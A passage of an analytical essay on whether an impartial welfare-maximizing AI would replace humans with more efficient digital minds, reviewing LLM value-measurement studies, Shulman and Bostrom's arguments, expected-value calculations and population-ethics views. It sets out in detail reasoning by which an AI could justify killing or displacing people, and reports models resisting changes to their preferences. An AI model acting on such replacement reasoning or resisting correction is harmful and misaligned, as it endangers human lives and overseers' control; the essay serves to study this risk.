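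The size of the lean is much harder to determine. One critic reran the country experiment with the published code and got an exchange rate of about 6.2 American lives to one Japanese life. When the critic changed the wording so that each option also mentioned the people who would die, the rate fell to about 1.7. The original wording can be read as asking which of two pieces of news is more welcome, and good news from Japan does not normally imply deaths in America. The paper's first author replied that the team had meant the questions to be about news, and that the rates came much closer to one when models reasoned before answering.

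Changes in wording do not always matter this much. GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same when Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions in long software-engineering logs. These checks are compatible with the critic's result, because a list that runs from free kayaks to asteroid strikes will keep roughly the same order even if the gap in utility between two nationalities shrinks to almost nothing. The order of the outcomes is therefore better evidence than the exchange rates, which the replacement argument depends on.

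GPT-4o may also have ranked itself so highly partly because it interpreted "you" as a person, which is what the word means in most human writing. The same critic found that GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, valued QALYs much more when they went to "you" than when a note explained that "you" meant an AI assistant. It valued them even less when they went to an AI assistant and the word "you" was not used. If GPT-4o did interpret "you" as a person, its figure for the other AI agent is a better guide to how it ranks AI minds, and that figure was lower than the figure for most of the humans.

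Arctotherium later used a similar method in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* to compare how language models value people's lives by race and sex. Such comparisons can reveal prejudice, but they cover only humans.

### What animals can and cannot show

Experiments that weigh humans against animals come closer to testing the first change in Premise 2, from caring about humans to caring about all sentient beings. Speciesism is giving a being's interests less weight because of its species. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) describes 14 dilemmas in which a language model chooses between a boat carrying humans and a boat carrying dogs or pigs. Some dilemmas have one human and 1, 2, 10 or 100 animals, and in others the humans outnumber a single animal.

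Choosing one human over one pig is not necessarily speciesist, because the human may have more to lose. If a model chose one human over a hundred pigs, that would imply either that a pig's life contains very little welfare or that humans should not be traded for pigs at all. To separate these explanations, the researchers also compared humans with chimpanzees and stated the mental capacities of each. Both had high capacity in one case and low capacity in another, while a third case paired a highly capable human with a less capable chimpanzee. A model that favours the human even when the capacities are equal is responding to something other than capacity.

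A similar comparison would be useful for digital minds. When GPT-4o ranks an AI agent below most humans, the ranking may reflect doubt that the agent has any welfare, or a lower weight on welfare in digital minds. Good evidence that digital minds feel pleasure and pain could remove the doubt, but it would not so easily change the lower weight.

*HarvestBench* (2026) measures whether AI agents will pay to avoid killing animals. A related benchmark, which it cites, tests whether an AI travel agent will book its user a bullfight. Both test what an agent does while carrying out another task, which makes them harder to pass just by expressing concern.

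But an AI could score perfectly on all of these tests and still have no reason to replace anyone, because the dogs, pigs and chimpanzees in them already exist.

### Asking people

Language models did poorly when Khan and colleagues tested whether they could answer survey questions on behalf of people. The researchers told models to answer 180 questions as someone from a particular country would, and compared the results with real answers from 15 countries. On average, the models' answers were about six times as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. They were still almost twice as far away with instructions that the researchers had optimised on half of the questions, so another country's answers were, on average, a better guide to a country's views than a model's answers were.

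The "citizen assembly" in *Utility Engineering* should be interpreted with care, because no Americans took part. Mazeika and colleagues took profiles from the US census, with details such as age, job and income, and had a language model vote as six of these imaginary citizens on each question. This is a sensible way to produce a training target, but the votes show a model's simulation of Americans' views.

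Researchers who survey people need to ask separately whether an extra happy person makes the world better and whether a digital mind's pleasure matters as much as a human's. A couple might think it good to have a happy child but see no value in a happy program. A software engineer might want legal protection for conscious programs but see no reason to create more of them. Someone could hold both beliefs and still be appalled at the idea of killing people to make room for digital minds, so wide support for both would not show that people favour replacement.

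People's answers also depend on how a question is asked. Khan and colleagues borrowed several of their manipulations from research on human surveys, where changing the number of points on a scale or asking for reasons can change the result. Researchers should therefore ask both people and models the same question in several forms.

### A more direct test

None of the choices described so far is between living people and happier minds that nobody has made yet. The example of the island with ten people and one power station is a simple way to test that choice. A researcher could tell a model or a person that all the lives involved are equally good and the digital minds are certainly sentient, then change one feature of the choice at a time.

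| Choice | What it would suggest if the respondent chose the digital minds |
|---|---|
| Leave spare power unused, or use it to create a thousand happy minds at no cost to the ten people | The respondent sees a reason to create happy beings |
| Save the ten people, or a thousand digital minds that are already running | The respondent gives digital welfare substantial weight, and numbers count |
| Keep the ten people alive, or let them die and create a thousand minds with their power | The respondent accepts replacement even when it kills people |
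| After the ten have lived full lives, give the power to their descendants or to a thousand new minds | The respondent accepts gradual replacement |

The third choice is the most important, and the others help explain the answer to it. Someone who chose the digital minds in the first two cases but kept the people alive in the third would be a counterexample to the idea that impartial concern leads directly to replacement. The researcher could then raise the number of digital minds from a thousand to a million or a billion. If the respondent eventually switches to the digital minds, they are weighing the people's lives against welfare. If they never switch, they may be treating the killing as forbidden, which a utility scale represents poorly because it would have to give the killing an infinitely low value.

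The researcher could also vary whether the ten people object, to separate respect for their wishes from concern for welfare alone. The researcher should include a no-preference option, swap the order, state plainly who dies under each option, and ask some respondents to reason before answering. Khan and colleagues recommend registering such a plan in advance, so nobody can pick out the most alarming version afterwards.

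### From answers to conduct

Even clear answers to these questions might not predict what a model would do. Mazeika and colleagues tried to go further by asking open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This shows that the utilities predict more than choices between "A" and "B", but the questions were still hypothetical. A model that managed a real power station would have a job to do, instructions to follow and thousands of lines of other text to consider, and might never think about the value of a life. Researchers could test conduct by putting an AI agent in charge of a simulated power station, letting it discover that it could run happy minds by cutting off people's heating, and watching what it did without asking for its opinion.

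Training can also change the answers. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to agree with their simulated citizens, and the share of test questions on which it matched the majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. GPT-4o's preferences in 2024 are therefore limited evidence about a later model with different training. They are still some evidence, because more capable models had more similar utilities. The researchers suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text, so later models might share some of the same tendencies.

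Predicting what a far more capable AI would value after long reflection is harder still. Mazeika and colleagues asked models about futures in which their own preferences had reversed. Larger models tended to be more averse to reversals of their strongest preferences. This fits Ngo's suggestion that an AI would resist changes it could see coming. But the researchers told the models that their preferences would reverse, whereas Habryka worried about changes that an AI would not recognize as reversals while going through them.

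The first author's remark about reasoning is the closest thing here to evidence about reflection, but it covers only the reasoning a model does before it answers. During that reasoning, the models moved towards treating human lives equally. The reasoning may have clarified the models' values, or it may have led them to reproduce a decent-sounding answer. The comparisons were between people who already existed, so the result doesn't show whether more reasoning would lead a model to give the same weight to minds that nobody has built.

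## Why digital minds might yield more welfare from the same resources

Premise 3 is that other minds could get more welfare from the resources people consume. Otherwise, an AI that gave equal weight to all welfare would have no reason to replace people. The premise is mostly a claim about engineering, although the theory of welfare determines what the engineers would be trying to produce. Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which a digital mind might get more welfare than a human from the same resources. They regard some of these as speculative, but think the overall case is fairly robust because any one of them would be enough to make super-beneficiaries possible.

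### Copies, upkeep and speed

Fast copying, low living costs and high speed could each help on almost any theory of welfare, provided digital minds have welfare at all.

A digital mind is software, so it is easy to copy. Humans take nine months to produce a baby and many years to raise it, while a computer could start another copy of a mature mind as soon as there was hardware to run it. A digital population could therefore grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population does in centuries.

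More copies mean more welfare only if each copy counts separately. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that an exact copy might be the same person running twice instead of a new person. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman 2023) tentatively suggests that two runs of a program contain twice as much conscious experience as one. For a hedonist, a second run of a pleasant experience would then add welfare even if it isn't a new person, because pleasure counts no matter who has it. It is less obvious that fulfilling a wish shared by a thousand identical copies counts a thousand times.

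Easy copying also makes minds easy to discard. An owner could delete an outdated mind and run the newest version on the same hardware, so a digital population might include huge numbers of very short lives. If death is bad in itself, apart from the years it takes away, this turnover would lower total welfare.

Digital minds could also be cheap to support. They don't need farmland or hospitals, they don't have to age, and a virtual house costs much less than a real one. The price of computing has fallen enormously, and Shulman and Bostrom expect that supporting a digital mind will eventually cost far less than supporting a human. A critic working for the consultancy Arb Research objects in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* that the pair offer little evidence for this beyond the trend in hardware prices.

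Computer chips run millions of times faster than neurons fire, so Shulman and Bostrom think a digital mind with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than a person. If welfare depends on how long a life feels, a mind that lived a thousand subjective years in one calendar year would get a thousand years' worth of welfare.

But running a mind faster takes more hardware. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that doubling a mind's speed would take close to double the hardware, at least until speeds were well above human. On that estimate, speed does little to raise welfare per unit of resources. It does let an individual turn extra wealth into extra life, which humans can hardly do at all. This could matter to an AI that wanted to benefit only those who already exist, since speeding up an existing mind doesn't create anyone new.

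### An example with energy

Suppose the world uses energy at an average rate of 2.4 kilowatts per person, which covers everything from cooking to steelmaking. Suppose also that a digital mind runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. The energy that supports one person could then support

2,400 W ÷ 20 W = 120

digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom have a hypothetical case with the same ratio, in which the energy that keeps one human alive for a month keeps ten digital minds running for a year. If each of these minds had as good a life as a human, then *d*, the welfare that a unit of resources yields in digital minds, would be 120 times *h*, the welfare it yields in humans.

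If each mind ran ten times as fast without using more power, the digital minds would have 1,200 years of experience for every year of human life. If power rose in proportion to speed, each mind would draw 200 watts and the same energy would support only 12 of them. Together they would have 120 years of experience for every year of human life, so the extra speed would add nothing to the total.

| Assumption | What happens if it is wrong |
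|---|---|
| The world uses 2.4 kW per person | The ratio rises or falls in proportion |
| A digital mind needs only 20 W | At 200 W the ratio is 12, and at 2.4 kW it is 1 |
| Cooling, repairs and chip factories add almost nothing to the 20 W | The ratio is too high, perhaps by a lot |
| Energy is the only scarce resource | A shortage of chips or metals could matter more |
| A digital life is as good as a human life | At half as good, the ratio is 60 |
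| Digital minds are sentient | If welfare requires sentience, the ratio is zero |
| A tenfold speed-up takes no extra power | The figure of 1,200 falls, possibly back to 120 |

The 20-watt figure is the least certain of these. A human brain runs on that much power, but nobody knows whether a computer could support an equally good life on it. The comparison also counts each person's share of the whole economy's energy use, but only the digital mind's own electricity. If we count only the food a person eats, 2,000 kilocalories a day is about 100 watts, and the digital mind's advantage is only fivefold.

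A fivefold advantage is enough for the replacement argument, because any advantage is enough if welfare is simply added up. A larger advantage mainly gives the argument more room for error, which matters when the AI doesn't know whether digital minds feel anything.

### Better lives

In the energy example, a digital life uses less energy than a human one but is no better. Shulman and Bostrom also describe ways a digital life could be better, and whether these would make it better depends much more on what welfare is.

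If pleasure counts toward welfare, a digital mind might have more welfare than a human on an ordinary day. Evolution shaped human moods to help our ancestors reproduce, so we enjoy food most when we are hungry, repeated pleasures grow dull, and we can enjoy high status only if other people have less of it. A designer could leave these limits out of a digital mind. Advanced technology might make humans happier too, but brain surgery or carefully adjusted drugs could be expensive, and drastic changes might destroy parts of our nature that we value.

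A digital mind might also feel pleasures stronger than any that a human brain can produce. Shulman and Bostrom argue for this by noting that an animal can lose far more in a few seconds than it can gain. A moment in a fire can deprive it of all its future offspring, while no single meal or mating adds nearly as much to its reproductive success. Natural selection would therefore have favored making the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. An engineer could design a mind without this pressure, and might make its pleasures as intense as our worst pains. This would matter to hedonists and to anyone else who counts pleasure as a good.

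On a preference theory, the easiest way to get more welfare from the same resources is to create minds that want very little. Shulman and Bostrom's examples are a wish that there be at least fourteen stars and a wish that someone press a particular red button at least once. A mind might have either wish without being conscious. Some philosophers would exclude such wishes as unreasonable, along with the wish to spend one's life counting blades of grass. But designers could also give digital minds ordinary wishes for love, knowledge and success, and use few resources to satisfy them in virtual reality. Excluding unreasonable wishes would therefore increase the resources needed for a good digital life, but digital minds could still be an efficient way to produce welfare.

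It is much harder to show that a digital mind could have stronger preferences than a human. In standard decision theory, a utility function describes an agent's choices, and it still describes the same choices if you multiply it by a positive number or add a constant. If *U* describes an agent's choices, so does 1,000*U* + 5. The agent's choices therefore cannot show that it wants everything a thousand times as much as someone else does.

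Comparing the strength of two agents' preferences requires a further rule. Rules that give every agent equal weight would exclude super-beneficiaries of this kind, but they might also give a digital thermostat as much weight as a person. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that psychological complexity and felt emotion might be relevant. The Arb Research critic replies that Shulman and Bostrom give hardly any argument that digital minds would have stronger preferences, and this route does look like the weakest of the nine.

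On an objective list theory, a digital mind could surpass us in several of the goods philosophers usually list. It might know more than any human could and be perfectly motivated to do what is right from the start. It could also keep up more friendships than we can, with deeper mutual understanding and for far longer. On another theory, which goes back to Aristotle, a being does well by fulfilling its own nature. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could match us at this, but are less sure what doing vastly better would mean. The critic adds that a mind pushed to the limit in one good might have little of the others. If a good life needs some balance, a mind that did nothing but prove theorems could be worse off than an ordinary person with a job and a few friends.

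### One being or many

Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as an individual, but the first route to becoming one on their list is being easy to copy. The Arb Research critic objects that this confuses a claim about efficiency with a claim about numbers. A trillion digital minds might have more total welfare than all humans just because there were so many of them, even if each one used its resources poorly. The companion post, *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, treats efficiency and numbers as separate predictions.

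The critic is right about copying. Premise 3 is about the rate at which resources become welfare, and a large population does not by itself show that the rate is high. The energy example shows that the rate can be high without any outstanding individuals, because each of its 120 minds lives an ordinary life on very little energy. Copying determines how quickly an AI could make use of that efficiency.

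The distinction also affects who has the stronger claim when there is not enough for everyone. If a single digital mind would gain a thousand times as much as a human from the last battery, it would have a stronger claim than that human, even when only the two of them are compared. Each of the 120 minds in the energy example has a claim no stronger than a human's, so they outweigh the human only together. Someone who refuses to add up different individuals' claims can therefore reject the case for favoring the 120, but needs another argument against favoring the single mind.

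Shulman and Bostrom also discuss "super-patients", beings whose interests count for more than a human's even when those interests are no stronger. The philosopher Shelly Kagan argues that moral status comes in degrees and depends partly on psychological capacities, which might be superhuman in a digital mind. An AI that is impartial in the sense of premise 2 would not treat any being as a super-patient, because it gives equal weight to equal welfare.

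It is harder to defend human priority over digital minds than over ants by appealing to our superior minds. If reason and emotional depth place us above ants, an AI with more of both might stand above us. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, find it suspiciously self-serving to claim that there is a threshold of moral status just below the human level and none higher.

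### From rich lives to hedonium

Hedonium is hypothetical matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of resources. One could arrive at it by starting with a rich digital life and removing whatever doesn't produce pleasure. Suppose a digital composer called Ada runs on 20 watts and enjoys her friends, work and memories. Five of those watts produce her pleasure, and the other 15 support sight, language and planning. If the pleasure can exist without the rest, the same power could run four minds that each feel as much pleasure as Ada and do nothing else.

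The human brain might similarly use more resources than welfare requires. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of the cortex processes detailed vision, yet blind people can be just as aware as sighted people and have the same moral status.

Variety also takes resources. Ada may be happiest in the minute after she finishes a piece of music. If only pleasure counts, and the same pleasure counts in full each time it occurs, repeating that minute would be better than letting her go on with her day. Humans would get bored, but a designer could remove boredom from a digital mind. The critic worries that a mind that never tired of a pleasure might get stuck on it. Such a life could still be wonderful according to hedonism, but it might be worse than a human life on a theory that values a balance of goods.

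This is why a pure pleasure view tends towards hedonium. On that view, friendship, knowledge and music matter only as means to pleasure, so they survive only as long as they are the most efficient way to produce it. An AI that kept looking for more efficient ways would have no reason to stop when the result no longer resembled a life.

The process might still stop early if great pleasure depended on other abilities. Bostrom and Shulman think that significant degrees of consciousness require substantial computation and complexity, and a mind too simple to love may also be unable to feel the joy of being loved. But nobody has shown that the strongest pleasures depend on such abilities. Preference theories have a similar problem, since a mind that wants only fourteen stars is no richer than hedonium. An objective list theory gives the strongest reason to preserve rich lives, especially if it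 requires a balance of goods.

Arbital's entry on cosmopolitan value imagines speakers who welcome a civilization of non-organic beings. These speakers have beings with daily lives in mind, so they might accept a world full of Adas but be appalled by one full of hedonium, even though both worlds satisfy premise 3.

### Ants and even smaller minds

The last of the nine routes is the size of a mind. A larger mind costs more to build and run, but it can presumably also have more welfare, so what matters is which of the two grows faster. Suppose that a mind costing *c* has welfare *kcᵃ*, where *k* and *a* are constants. A stock of resources *R* can support *R*/*c* such minds, so total welfare is

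*W* = (*R*/*c*) × *kcᵃ* = *kRcᵃ⁻¹*.

If *a* is less than 1, dividing the same resources among smaller minds yields more total welfare. For example, if *a* is one half, a mind that uses a hundredth of the resources has a tenth of the welfare, so a hundred small minds together have ten times the welfare of one large mind that uses the same total resources. If *a* is greater than 1, a few giant minds yield more welfare. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a surprising coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient, though they allow that there could be a threshold near our level.

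*Moral Value for Sentient Animals*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, applies the case for small minds to a hypothetical superintelligence that gives every ant the same moral worth as a human. There are about 20 quadrillion ants, or about 2.5 million per person, and an ant needs roughly one ten-millionth of the resources a person does. The AI would therefore humanely reduce the human population to zero to make room for more ants, then phase out the ants in favour of even smaller creatures.

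Valuing every ant as much as a human goes well beyond impartiality, since an ant may have very little welfare. But by the essay's figures, ants would still yield more welfare than humans from the same resources if each ant had more than one ten-millionth of a human's welfare.

The essay looks for a weighting that would avoid this result. Weighting animals by the logarithm of their number of synapses gives a human about 14 units of worth and an ant about 8, which still strongly favors ants. Only a weight proportional to the resources each animal needs removes the AI's preference for small creatures, and the essay concedes that this is a fudge factor with no other moral justification. This weight makes *d* equal to *h* in premise 3, so an AI that used it would have no reason to remove people or to keep them, since every way of dividing the resources would give the same total.

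In *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, Sebo (2023) reaches a similar result without assuming that ants and humans count equally. He assumes classical utilitarianism, including hedonism, and that a human can have more welfare than an insect. He says that utilitarians choosing between a population of humans and a population of ants should choose the ants if the ants would have more pleasure in total, all else equal. One could avoid this conclusion by rejecting hedonism, the adding of welfare or the duty to produce the best outcome, but Sebo thinks it is better to accept the conclusion than to reject any of them.

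Sebo doubts that utilitarians need to act on this conclusion soon. We don't know how to give ants good lives, and small animals often have many young, most of which die early. Humanity also has to survive if it is to spread happy life beyond Earth.

These considerations would give people little protection from a very capable AI. It could design minds that had no infancy to survive, and it would not need humans to look after them. Sebo expects that solar-powered networks of artificial minds could support a much larger and better-off population than space stations full of animals and people. He imagines utilitarian agents starting with both and later moving mostly to artificial minds. If small minds are more efficient, those artificial minds might be extremely simple. Shulman and Bostrom observe that vast numbers of digital minds that barely qualify as minds would then take precedence over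 insects as well as people.

### Would the digital minds feel anything?

Bostrom and Shulman assume that a computer could be conscious if it carried out the right computation. Some philosophers tie consciousness to biology instead, and the Arb Research critic notes that on such accounts digital minds might have no interests. If those philosophers are right and welfare requires sentience, premise 3 is false even if digital minds use very little electricity.

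*The importance of getting digital consciousness right*, a 2022 Effective Altruism Forum post by a writer with a background in the philosophy of consciousness, predicts that experts will probably not agree within thirty years on which digital minds are conscious. Recent theories range from the view that nothing is conscious to the view that everything is. The writer expected the public to judge digital minds by their behaviour, as people judge their pets, and feared a future full of what philosophers call zombies, systems that seem to love each other and enjoy their lives but feel nothing.

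An AI could make the same mistake. People often write about joy, so a program trained on human writing might describe joy whether or not it felt any. When the writer of the post asked GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, whether it was conscious, it answered that it did feel like something to be GPT-3. An AI that trusted such reports could replace billions of people and leave a world with no welfare in it, possibly with nobody left to notice the mistake.

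One commenter on the post thought the opposite mistake would be worse, because people could cause astronomical suffering in digital minds without realizing the minds were sentient. The post's writer considered this less likely, arguing that suffering is a specialized product of natural selection that engineers would probably not create by accident.

Under a preference theory of welfare that doesn't require consciousness, it would matter less if digital minds lacked consciousness, because their preferences could still be satisfied. But many people would see that as a reason to doubt the theory.

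Even if digital minds are sentient, it may be impossible to compare their welfare with ours, because nobody can put pleasures from two different minds side by side. The Arb Research critic was inclined to think that the most intense pleasure is equally intense in every conscious mind. This would rule out minds with a wider range of pleasure than ours, but it would strengthen the case for tiny minds, because they could reach the same peak with far fewer resources.

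A commenter objected that one mind's worst suffering might be 20 times as intense as its best pleasure, while another's might be 40 times as intense. In that case, no single scale could match the two minds at both ends and at zero. The critic conceded that this probably defeated the simple version of the idea. The commenter suggested making a digital copy of a human brain and changing it step by step, so that each version felt a little more intensely than the last. This might allow comparisons with minds that resemble ours, but would be much less useful for minds that produce their feelings in a very different way.

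In *Artificially sentient beings*, Akova (2023) considers minds whose good and bad feelings are not forms of happiness or suffering. A hedonist would need a different theory of welfare for them, or would have to treat some unfamiliar feeling as equivalent to happiness, which Akova expects to be bitterly controversial. If there is no common scale, *d* and *h* are in different units and cannot be compared. An AI that recognized this could not use the sum to justify replacing anyone. But it might build digital minds similar enough to humans to make the comparison possible.

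### Small probabilities and large numbers

Doubt about sentience does not necessarily protect humans, because an AI could include the doubt in its calculation. The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If digital minds have a probability *p* of being sentient, and no welfare if they are not, the expected welfare from each unit of resources is *p* × *d*. Replacement comes out ahead if

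*p* × *d* > *h*, or *p* > *h*/*d*.

In the energy example, *d* is 120 times *h*, so any probability above 1 in 120 is enough to favour replacement. An AI that was 99 per cent sure that digital minds felt nothing would still replace us, because 1 per cent of *d* is 1.2 times *h*. It would accept a 99 per cent chance of ending all human welfare and putting nothing in its place. If digital minds were a million times as efficient as humans, a probability just above one in a million would be enough.

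Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong make a similar calculation for insects. If there is a 10 per cent chance that each of the roughly 10¹⁹ insects has a millionth of a human's sentience, their expected total equals that of a trillion humans, more than a hundred times the real human population. They also imagine a planet covered in server farms that have a 1 per cent chance of hosting a hundred trillion blissfully happy AIs, so the expected number of happy minds is again a trillion. They agree that certain familiar moral principles would make humans a low priority, but one is tempted to accept that result, while the other is more inclined to revise the principles.

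Sebo calls an extreme version of this problem "Pascal's bugging". The name comes from Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a mugger promises larger and larger rewards until handing over the money seems rational even if there is only a minute chance that he is honest. A large enough population of microbes could likewise outweigh humanity even if the chance that they feel anything is extremely low. One reply is to ignore very small probabilities. This may work for microbes, but a 1 per cent chance that digital minds are sentient is too large to ignore, since people buy insurance against less likely events.

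The AI could instead be cautious and accept a lower expected value to avoid the worst outcome. Whether this would help humans depends on which outcome it considered worst, and Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that caution does not specify which mistake to avoid. The AI would leave people alone if it feared a world of minds without consciousness, but it might not if it feared neglecting trillions of sentient minds.

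Digital minds might also suffer. Akova notes that even a one-in-a-million chance of creating fast-multiplying beings with bad lives could have an enormous negative expected value. If the AI expected misery to be as likely and as intense as happiness, the two would cancel out, and it would have little reason to replace humans. But since the AI would design these minds, it would presumably think misery less likely than happiness.

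A better reason for the AI to hold back is that it could investigate first. Suppose again that digital minds have a 1 per cent chance of being sentient and would be 120 times as efficient as humans. Replacing people at once has an expected value of 1.2 times the welfare that humans would have had. If the AI could find out the truth first, and replaced people only if digital minds turned out to be sentient, the expected value would be

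0.01 × 120 + 0.99 × 1 = 2.19.

Investigating would therefore be worth almost twice as much as acting immediately, as long as it did not take too much of the available time. With an efficiency ratio of a million, the benefit of knowing would be only about one part in ten thousand of the expected total, but one ten-thousandth of a billion years is still 100,000 years, which is plenty of time for research. The delay would protect humans only until the AI had its answer. If there is no way to find out whether a digital mind feels anything, waiting would not help, and the AI would eventually face the same bet.

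## Which ways of adding up welfare favour replacement

Suppose the AI has settled the question of sentience, and digital minds do have good lives and need fewer resources than people. What it does next depends on how it combines the welfare of different beings, which is the subject of premise 4. Philosophers have proposed several alternatives to simple addition, often because they disliked what addition implies, but few of these protect humans from replacement.

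### Why a sum leaves nothing for humans

Given the six premises, a simple sum of welfare is highest when humans get no resources, even if digital minds are only slightly more efficient. If digital minds are one per cent more efficient, 100 units of resources yield 100 units of welfare when humans get them all, 100.5 when they are split evenly and 101 when digital minds get them all.

An AI that maximizes value stops moving resources between two uses when one more unit would do equal good in either. With a simple sum of welfare this never happens, because the hundredth unit put into a use does as much good as the first. The best allocation therefore puts all the resources into the more efficient use, which economists call a corner solution.

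Diminishing returns within a human life don't change this by themselves. Suppose a person gets 10 units of welfare from her first unit of resources and only 2 more from a second. The AI would take the second unit away and then compare digital minds with people living on one unit each. If digital minds get 11 units of welfare from each unit of resources, the AI again gives humans nothing.

Humans keep a share only if extra digital welfare becomes less valuable as it accumulates. Several theories give extra welfare less value in some circumstances, but it matters a great deal whether this reduction applies to each individual, each group or the whole population.

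### Hong's chain of replacements

Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, looks for a theory that counts only welfare but doesn't favour replacing humans. He assumes consequentialism, the view that what we ought to do depends only on how good the results are, and takes it as fixed that sacrificing humanity to Nozick's utility monster would be wrong. He thinks there may well be other reasons against replacement, such as deontological ones, but wants "Team Humanity" to be open to people who reject those reasons. He also worries that welfarists who think replacement is obligatory could endanger humanity.

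Hong supposes that the resources for one happy human could support ten digital minds, each with 100 times the human's welfare. Under the principle he calls Beneficent Replacement, replacing one happy human with ten such minds makes any population better if nothing else changes.

Suppose all resources support 100 humans. Beneficent Replacement implies that 99 humans and ten digital minds would be better, and 98 humans and twenty digital minds better still. After a hundred replacements, there are 1,000 digital minds and no humans. If each population is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C), the population without humans is the best of all. Anyone who thinks some mixed population is better has to reject Beneficent Replacement.

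### Putting numbers into the theories

*Population Ethics*, a survey on the website utilitarianism.net, divides the main theories into total, average, variable-value, critical-level and person-affecting views. Person-affecting views need separate treatment because they depend on who exists. The others, and some views about priority and equality, depend only on how many beings there are at each level of welfare. If each of Hong's humans has a welfare of 1, the two ends of his chain compare as follows.

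| View | 100 humans | 1,000 digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average welfare | 1 | 100 |
| Prioritarian, adding square roots | 100 | 10,000 |
| Prioritarian, ignoring any welfare above 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Critical level of 0.5 | 50 | 99,500 |
| Total welfare minus a penalty for inequality | 100 | 100,000 |

Prioritarians give a gain more weight when it goes to a being who is worse off. One common method is to add up the square roots of everyone's welfare. If each digital mind has 100 times a human's welfare, it counts for 10 times as much as a human, because the square root of 100 is 10. Ten digital minds then count for 100 times as much as one human, instead of 1,000 times. Hong also considers a more extreme version that ignores any welfare above the best human level, but even then there are still ten digital minds for each human.

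On a critical-level view, a life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some level *c*, and it counts for the amount by which it does so. Ten digital minds are better than one human if

10(100 − *c*) > 1 − *c*,

which is true whenever *c* is below 111. A higher level would block the replacement, but only because every life in the example would then make the world worse, human lives most of all. The best outcome would be one with nobody in it. At a more modest level of 0.5, the human counts for 0.5 and the ten minds for 995, so their advantage grows from 1,000-fold to 1,990-fold.

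A critical level protects people from replacement by large numbers of minds with very low welfare. Someone who simply adds up welfare would replace one human with 2,000 minds that each have a welfare of 0.001. With a critical level of 0.1, adding those minds would make the world worse by 198 units.

Concern for equality gives humans little protection from replacement. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) defines a view that subtracts a penalty for inequality from total welfare. The penalty is the average difference in welfare between two members of the population, multiplied by the size of the population and by a constant below one half. (With a larger constant, making someone happier could make the world worse.) Hong's first replacement creates a very unequal world, with 99 humans and ten minds that are each 100 times better off. With a constant of 0.4, total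 welfare is 1,099 and the penalty is about 719, which leaves 380, compared with the original 100. By the end of the chain everyone is equally happy and the penalty is zero, so an egalitarian AI would have an additional reason to replace the last few humans.

### The average view

On the average view, humans can make the world worse even if they use no resources. Adding one of Hong's humans to his 1,000 digital minds lowers average welfare from 100 to about 99.9. Variable-value views, which behave like the total view for small populations and like the average view for large ones, imply the same thing once there are enough happy digital minds. An AI that cared about total welfare would still let people live on any resources the digital minds could not use.

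But Hong's digital minds are happier than humans as well as more numerous. In the energy example, the energy that supports one person could run 120 digital minds with ordinary human welfare. Replacing people with these minds would multiply total welfare by 120 and leave the average unchanged. If each digital life were 10 per cent worse than a human life, the total would still rise 108-fold, but the average would fall. On the average view, then, using less energy does not seem to be enough reason to replace humans.

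This protection may disappear once the AI counts everyone else, including animals, past generations and perhaps aliens. Suppose there are a trillion such beings, unaffected by the AI's choice, with an average welfare of zero. The AI can keep 100 humans at 1 or replace them with 12,000 digital minds at 0.9. The digital population has the lower average on its own. But when the trillion others are included, adding anyone above zero raises the average, and the digital minds raise it about 108 times as much as the humans do.

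Tarsney and Thomas prove a general version of this result. When the unaffected population is large enough, the average view ranks outcomes the same way as a critical-level view whose critical level is that population's average welfare. Variable-value views behave the same way. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real unaffected population is much larger than the present human population, though they acknowledge that versions of the average view that count only future beings challenge their argument. An AI that adopted the average view to avoid the implications of summing welfare could therefore end up with most of those implications anyway.

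### Views that depend on who exists

Person-affecting views start from the idea that making people happy is good, but creating happy people is not good in itself. The digital minds in Hong's replacement cases would otherwise never have existed. He assumes that existing with a good life is neither better nor worse for someone than never existing, so these minds don't gain from the replacement.

On a weak person-affecting view, replacement is no improvement as far as benefits to individuals are concerned, but it can still be better overall because of other considerations, such as total welfare. An example that Hong adapts from Parfit shows why philosophers allow for these other considerations. If the present generation exploits the environment, it has a welfare of 110 and future people have 50. If it conserves the environment, it has 100 and a different set of future people also have 100. Exploitation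 makes nobody worse off, since the people at 50 would not otherwise have been born, but conserving still seems better. A weak view can explain this by appealing to total or average welfare, but the same appeal implies that happy digital minds are better than less happy humans.

On a strong person-affecting view, one outcome is better or worse than another only if it is better or worse for someone. None of the replacements in Hong's chain would then be an improvement, so Beneficent Replacement would be false. Of the familiar views Hong surveys, only strong person-affecting views rule it out.

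The drawback is that he has to treat populations with different members as incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose instead that the populations before and after the first replacement were equally good. One of the new minds, whom Hong calls Super Siri, could have been 100 times happier. The population with the happier Super Siri would be better than the one with the ordinary Super Siri, since she gains and nobody loses. It would therefore also be better than the original population, in which she does not exist. But it is not better for anyone than the original, so this contradicts the strong view.

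Incomparability removes the AI's reason to replace humans without giving it a reason to keep them. It also means conserving the environment is no better than exploiting it. Shulman and Bostrom note that a strict view of this type implies we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations.

Hong gives an example in which it isn't even clear that killing makes things worse. In one world, Alice lives alone. In another, someone kills Alice to produce Bob. These worlds are incomparable because they have different members. The killing is worse only when compared with a third world in which Alice and Bob both live.

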